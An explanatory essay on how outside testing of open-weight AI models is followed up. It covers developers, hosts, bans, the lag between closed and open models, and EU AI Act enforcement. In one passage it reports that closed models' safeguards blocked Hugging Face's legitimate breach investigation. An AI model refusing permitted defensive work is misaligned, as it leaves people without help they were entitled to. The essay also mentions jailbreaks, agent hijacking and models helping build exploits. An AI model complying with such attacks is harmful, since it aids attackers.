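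It is harder to show that outside tests changed a model. CAISI reported on 17 July 2026 that GLM-5.2 never refused its exploit-building tasks, and four weeks later Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons. The report may have contributed, but Z.ai also knew that the new model was much better at hacking, which could explain the delay by itself. Similarly, three months after the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, Moonshot announced that it had filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. That same month, China proposed export controls on AI for generating malware, so Moonshot may have been responding more to the Chinese government than to the institutes' tests.

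The evidence is mixed on whether DeepSeek acts on outside findings. FAR.AI found that a publicly posted jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on V4 Pro, so DeepSeek had either missed the attack or failed to fix the weakness. But the August version of V4 Pro was much safer in Concordia AI's tests, and DeepSeek has since promised to test models without the hosted service's filters. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's assessment, so it is more likely to use those results than results from an evaluator it didn't hire.

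A better test of cause would be to run the published attacks and close variations of them on the new version. If the new version resists only the published attacks, its developer probably trained against them, and the fix is too narrow to help much.

Developers are least likely to fix behaviour that their own government requires. CNAS attributes the political slant of Chinese models partly to rules that require developers to follow "core socialist values", and a critical report from Washington does not change those rules. Open weights help in such cases because users can retrain their own copies without the developer's agreement, as several groups did with R1.

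### Hosts

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, so a host that acts on a finding can affect many users at once. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. A host can add filters, watch for misuse, ban customers or stop offering the model.

There is little public evidence that the largest hosts test these models before offering them. CNAS found that, as of June 2026, Microsoft was the only major cloud provider that had claimed to test a Chinese model rigorously, a claim it made when it began offering R1. Amazon and Google had never publicly claimed to have tested one, though they may have tested them privately. Microsoft's claim does not cover everything a customer might care about, since researchers later found that DeepSeek-V3 still followed Chinese censorship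 when they used it through Microsoft's cloud.

CNAS wants the US government to write testing guidelines for companies that host models from "foreign adversary" developers, and wants hosts to publish their test results before offering a model. Customers could then compare hosts. The proposal would be even more useful if it covered every open-weight model, because a poorly protected model from France or the United States creates the same problems for a host.

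### Bans and purchasing rules

The first government actions against DeepSeek mostly concerned its app. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea at the request of the data protection authority there, though people who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. Australia told government departments to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices.

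These measures came months before CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, so the evaluation cannot have caused them. They reflected the authorities' worries about data and security and had little to do with how the model answered questions. They also did not stop people in Rome or Seoul from downloading R1 and running it at home.

The United States went further in its defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek from its systems. CAISI's hijacking results strengthened the argument for such rules, but members of Congress had proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices before CAISI reported.

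Other American measures do not restrict the use of a model. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List under its former name, Zhipu. The listing limits what American companies can export to Z.ai, but it did not prevent Z.ai from building GLM-5.3 and does not prevent American companies from downloading the model.

A ban also works only if an organisation knows which models it uses. A department can search for a file called DeepSeek, but it can't easily find a modified copy inside a supplier's product. Even if it finds one, it may struggle to replace it. CNAS argues that a small start-up can switch models with modest effort, but that switching is harder for a large company or ministry that has built its software, tests and procedures around one model. The chairmen who led the House committees' inquiry compare the problem to Chinese telephone equipment. According to the House Homeland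 Security Committee, the House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the committees' warning that removing Chinese models could likewise take years and cost billions. That may be too pessimistic, since replacing a model doesn't require removing equipment from masts, and the chairmen write that replacing modified versions can take "months of work". But the cost of acting on a finding rises as more products come to depend on the model, which is a good reason to publish findings early.

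### The preparation window

UK AISI argues for preparing during the lag between closed and open-weight models, which it put at four to seven months for hacking. When a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability, defenders with access can use it to find and fix flaws. Many of those flaws should be gone by the time an open-weight model catches up and gives attackers similar ability without the safeguards.

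Suppose defenders need two months to find a set of flaws and write fixes, and that afterwards half of the remaining vulnerable machines install the fixes each month. If the lag is four months, two months are left for installation, and (1/2)^2 = 25% of the machines are still vulnerable when the open-weight model arrives. If the lag is seven months, five are left, and (1/2)^5 ≈ 3% are still vulnerable. In this invented example, three extra months cut the number of vulnerable machines by a factor of eight, which is why a disagreement over whether the lag is four months or seven matters in practice.

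Defenders need access to the closed model for the window to help. Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos to a select group of American organisations (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*). A bank in South Korea or a ministry in Thailand could benefit from fixes to widely used software, but could not use the model to check its own systems. Access is also not enough if the model refuses the work. After its breach, Hugging Face had access to leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked its investigation.

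Attackers must also lack equivalent tools during the window. But they might jailbreak the closed model, steal its weights or have a better model that nobody else knows about. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said it was "quite possible" that China has very good models it keeps private, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). UK AISI measures the lag between published models, so defenders may have much less time, or none, against a government with unpublished ones.

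Finally, the window is useful only if people can defend against the danger within months, which makes it much more useful for hacking than for biology. Software makers can repair a browser flaw quickly, although many hospitals and factories run old systems that they rarely update. Preparing for a new biological threat could mean developing vaccines or stockpiling equipment, which may take years.

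Testing after release is useful even when it is late. Defenders learn from it that attackers now have a given ability and how long the last window lasted, though not how long the next one will be. AISI points out that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences, which is sound advice however long the next window turns out to be.

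### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has the broadest legal power to follow up on a finding. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its AI Office can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, and have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers if talks are not enough.

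The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with turnover below €500 million can therefore be fined more than 3% of it. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) describes rules from July 2026 that let the Commission examine a model through its API, source code or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to help.

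The Commission has used the first of these powers. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission did not name them. Its spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

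*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a European Commission spokesman, asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. So by late November there was no public sign that the Commission had gone beyond asking questions, and the companies it was known to be questioning were American developers of closed models.

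A small staff is one likely reason for the slow start. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, recommended at least 160 supervisors of general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

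Mistral is the easiest of the five developers for the Commission to regulate because it is based in the EU, has signed the EU's code of practice and would find it hard to ignore a fine. If an outside tester found that a Mistral model gave dangerous help with weapons, the Commission could ask for Mistral's own test results, evaluate the model and order changes. Even a recall would not remove the copies already on other people's machines.

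The Act also applies to Chinese developers that offer models in the EU. MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* describes an internal document showing that the AI Office is closely monitoring DeepSeek. But developers that release models under a free and open-source licence do not have to appoint a representative in the EU (Friedl, 2025), so there may be nobody in Europe to answer inquiries. This exemption may not cover every Chinese model. The House committees found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which may make those licences too restrictive to qualify.

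Models with systemic risk get no such exemption, so it matters whether a model passes the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations. A common way to estimate training operations is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. For DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, this gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24,

about a third of the threshold. R1's later training added to this total, and CSIS's *DeepSeek* considered it unclear whether the stricter duties would apply. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and Pinsent Masons notes that it must update the threshold when technology changes. Outside tests could be most useful to it here, as evidence that a cheaply trained model is dangerous enough to deserve the stricter rules.

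A transition period also applies to R1. Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, two and a half years after R1's release.

### Proposals for faster testing

CNAS complained in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after release. It wants the department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major release by seven leading Chinese developers. Major releases would include upgrades such as R1-0528 as well as new model families.

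Under the full proposal, CAISI would announce in advance which developers and models it would test, and would use a standard set of tests covering at least agent hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. Officials would get a classified version of the results within 96 hours. CNAS estimates the cost at $10 million to $20 million a year, which is one to two times CAISI's entire recent budget.

Some of the delay is easy to remove. CAISI finished its report on GLM-5.2 nine days before publishing it. But CAISI finished the report 22 days after the model's release, so faster publication alone would not bring the delay close to 72 hours.

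The proposed minimum is realistic, since most tests of jailbreaks and censorship consist of short questions that many computers can run at once. Hacking ability is harder to measure quickly. Japan's AI Safety Institute needed about 74 hours for its final run of GLM-5.3 on one benchmark, not counting a first run spoiled by incorrect settings. More machines can shorten a test, but a person still has to notice when a result looks wrong.

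CNAS argues that even a preliminary assessment is better than none. This is true of warnings, because one successful attack proves that the attack is possible, but less true of reassurance. A quick report should therefore describe what the model demonstrably did and leave any claim of safety to a later report.

Testers could also start before the weights are released. Moonshot and Z.ai have recently offered new models through their own services for days or weeks before releasing the weights. CAISI and UK AISI used such a gap to test Kimi K3, though Moonshot still released the weights. One drawback of testing a hosted version is that filters may affect the answers, but the developer gets the results while it can still decide not to release the weights.

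CNAS also complained that UK AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. UK AISI published results for two Chinese models the following month, but the complaint should not be credited with prompting this, because the institute had been measuring the lag of open-weight models internally since 2025.

The House committees' recommendations focus more on how models are used than on speed. The House Homeland Security Committee groups them under building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing those who illicitly copy American models' abilities, and setting lasting rules with allies. Smalley reports that the committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Better records of which models companies use would make every later finding more useful, because a warning about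 GLM-5.3 helps only those who know they have it.

In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Buyers would have more reason to believe findings from a body that tested American, French and Chinese models in the same way than from an agency paid to publicise the risks of one country's models.

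### Whether to require testing before release

The case for compulsory testing is that a developer cannot undo an open release. Suppose a model has a fault that does one unit of harm a week, outsiders find the fault three weeks after launch, and people use the model for two years. If the model is closed and the developer fixes the fault as soon as it is found, the total harm is 3 units. If the model is open-weight and nobody replaces their copy, the total is 104. Finding the fault before launch would therefore prevent about 35 times as much harm for the open-weight model as for the closed one. Many users would switch to a newer version, but those who want to misuse the fault would not.

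Running a benchmark costs very little compared with training a leading model. Retraining a model to find its worst-case abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, costs far more, but the developers of the most capable models can probably afford at least a smaller version of it. Voluntary testing has not been enough. Z.ai spent two extra weeks on GLM-5.3 before releasing it, and the model still refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks.

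Opponents can accept all of this and still object that a national law would bind the wrong developers. If a rival abroad publishes a model with the same fault eight weeks later, stopping the first release prevents 8 units of harm instead of 104. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. He also questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. An American rule could make matters worse if it discouraged American developers from releasing weights, because companies that wanted a downloadable model would have little choice but to use foreign ones that had not undergone the test.

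How much the law would hinder research depends on how it is written. Scientists rely on open weights for work that closed models do not allow. A university that had to commission biological and hacking tests for every small model would publish fewer models, and it might also fear liability for what others did with them. Limiting the requirement to models near or above the ability of the best existing open-weight model would exempt nearly all academic releases. Someone would still have to measure that ability. A regulator with the power to block releases could also become slow or favour large companies that have lawyers.

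With such a limit, the argument about research is weaker than the one about foreign developers. A government can require hosts and public buyers in its own country to use only tested models, which would give foreign developers a commercial reason to cooperate. But this requirement would not stop a criminal from downloading an untested model from a site abroad.

The EU can already require Mistral to assess its most capable models before launch. For the other four developers, only China's government could effectively impose such a rule. It has some reason to do so, since attackers have used AI agents against Chinese systems too, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Chinese regulators could extend their compulsory assessment of public chatbots to model weights, but they would have to add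 tests of hacking and biology.
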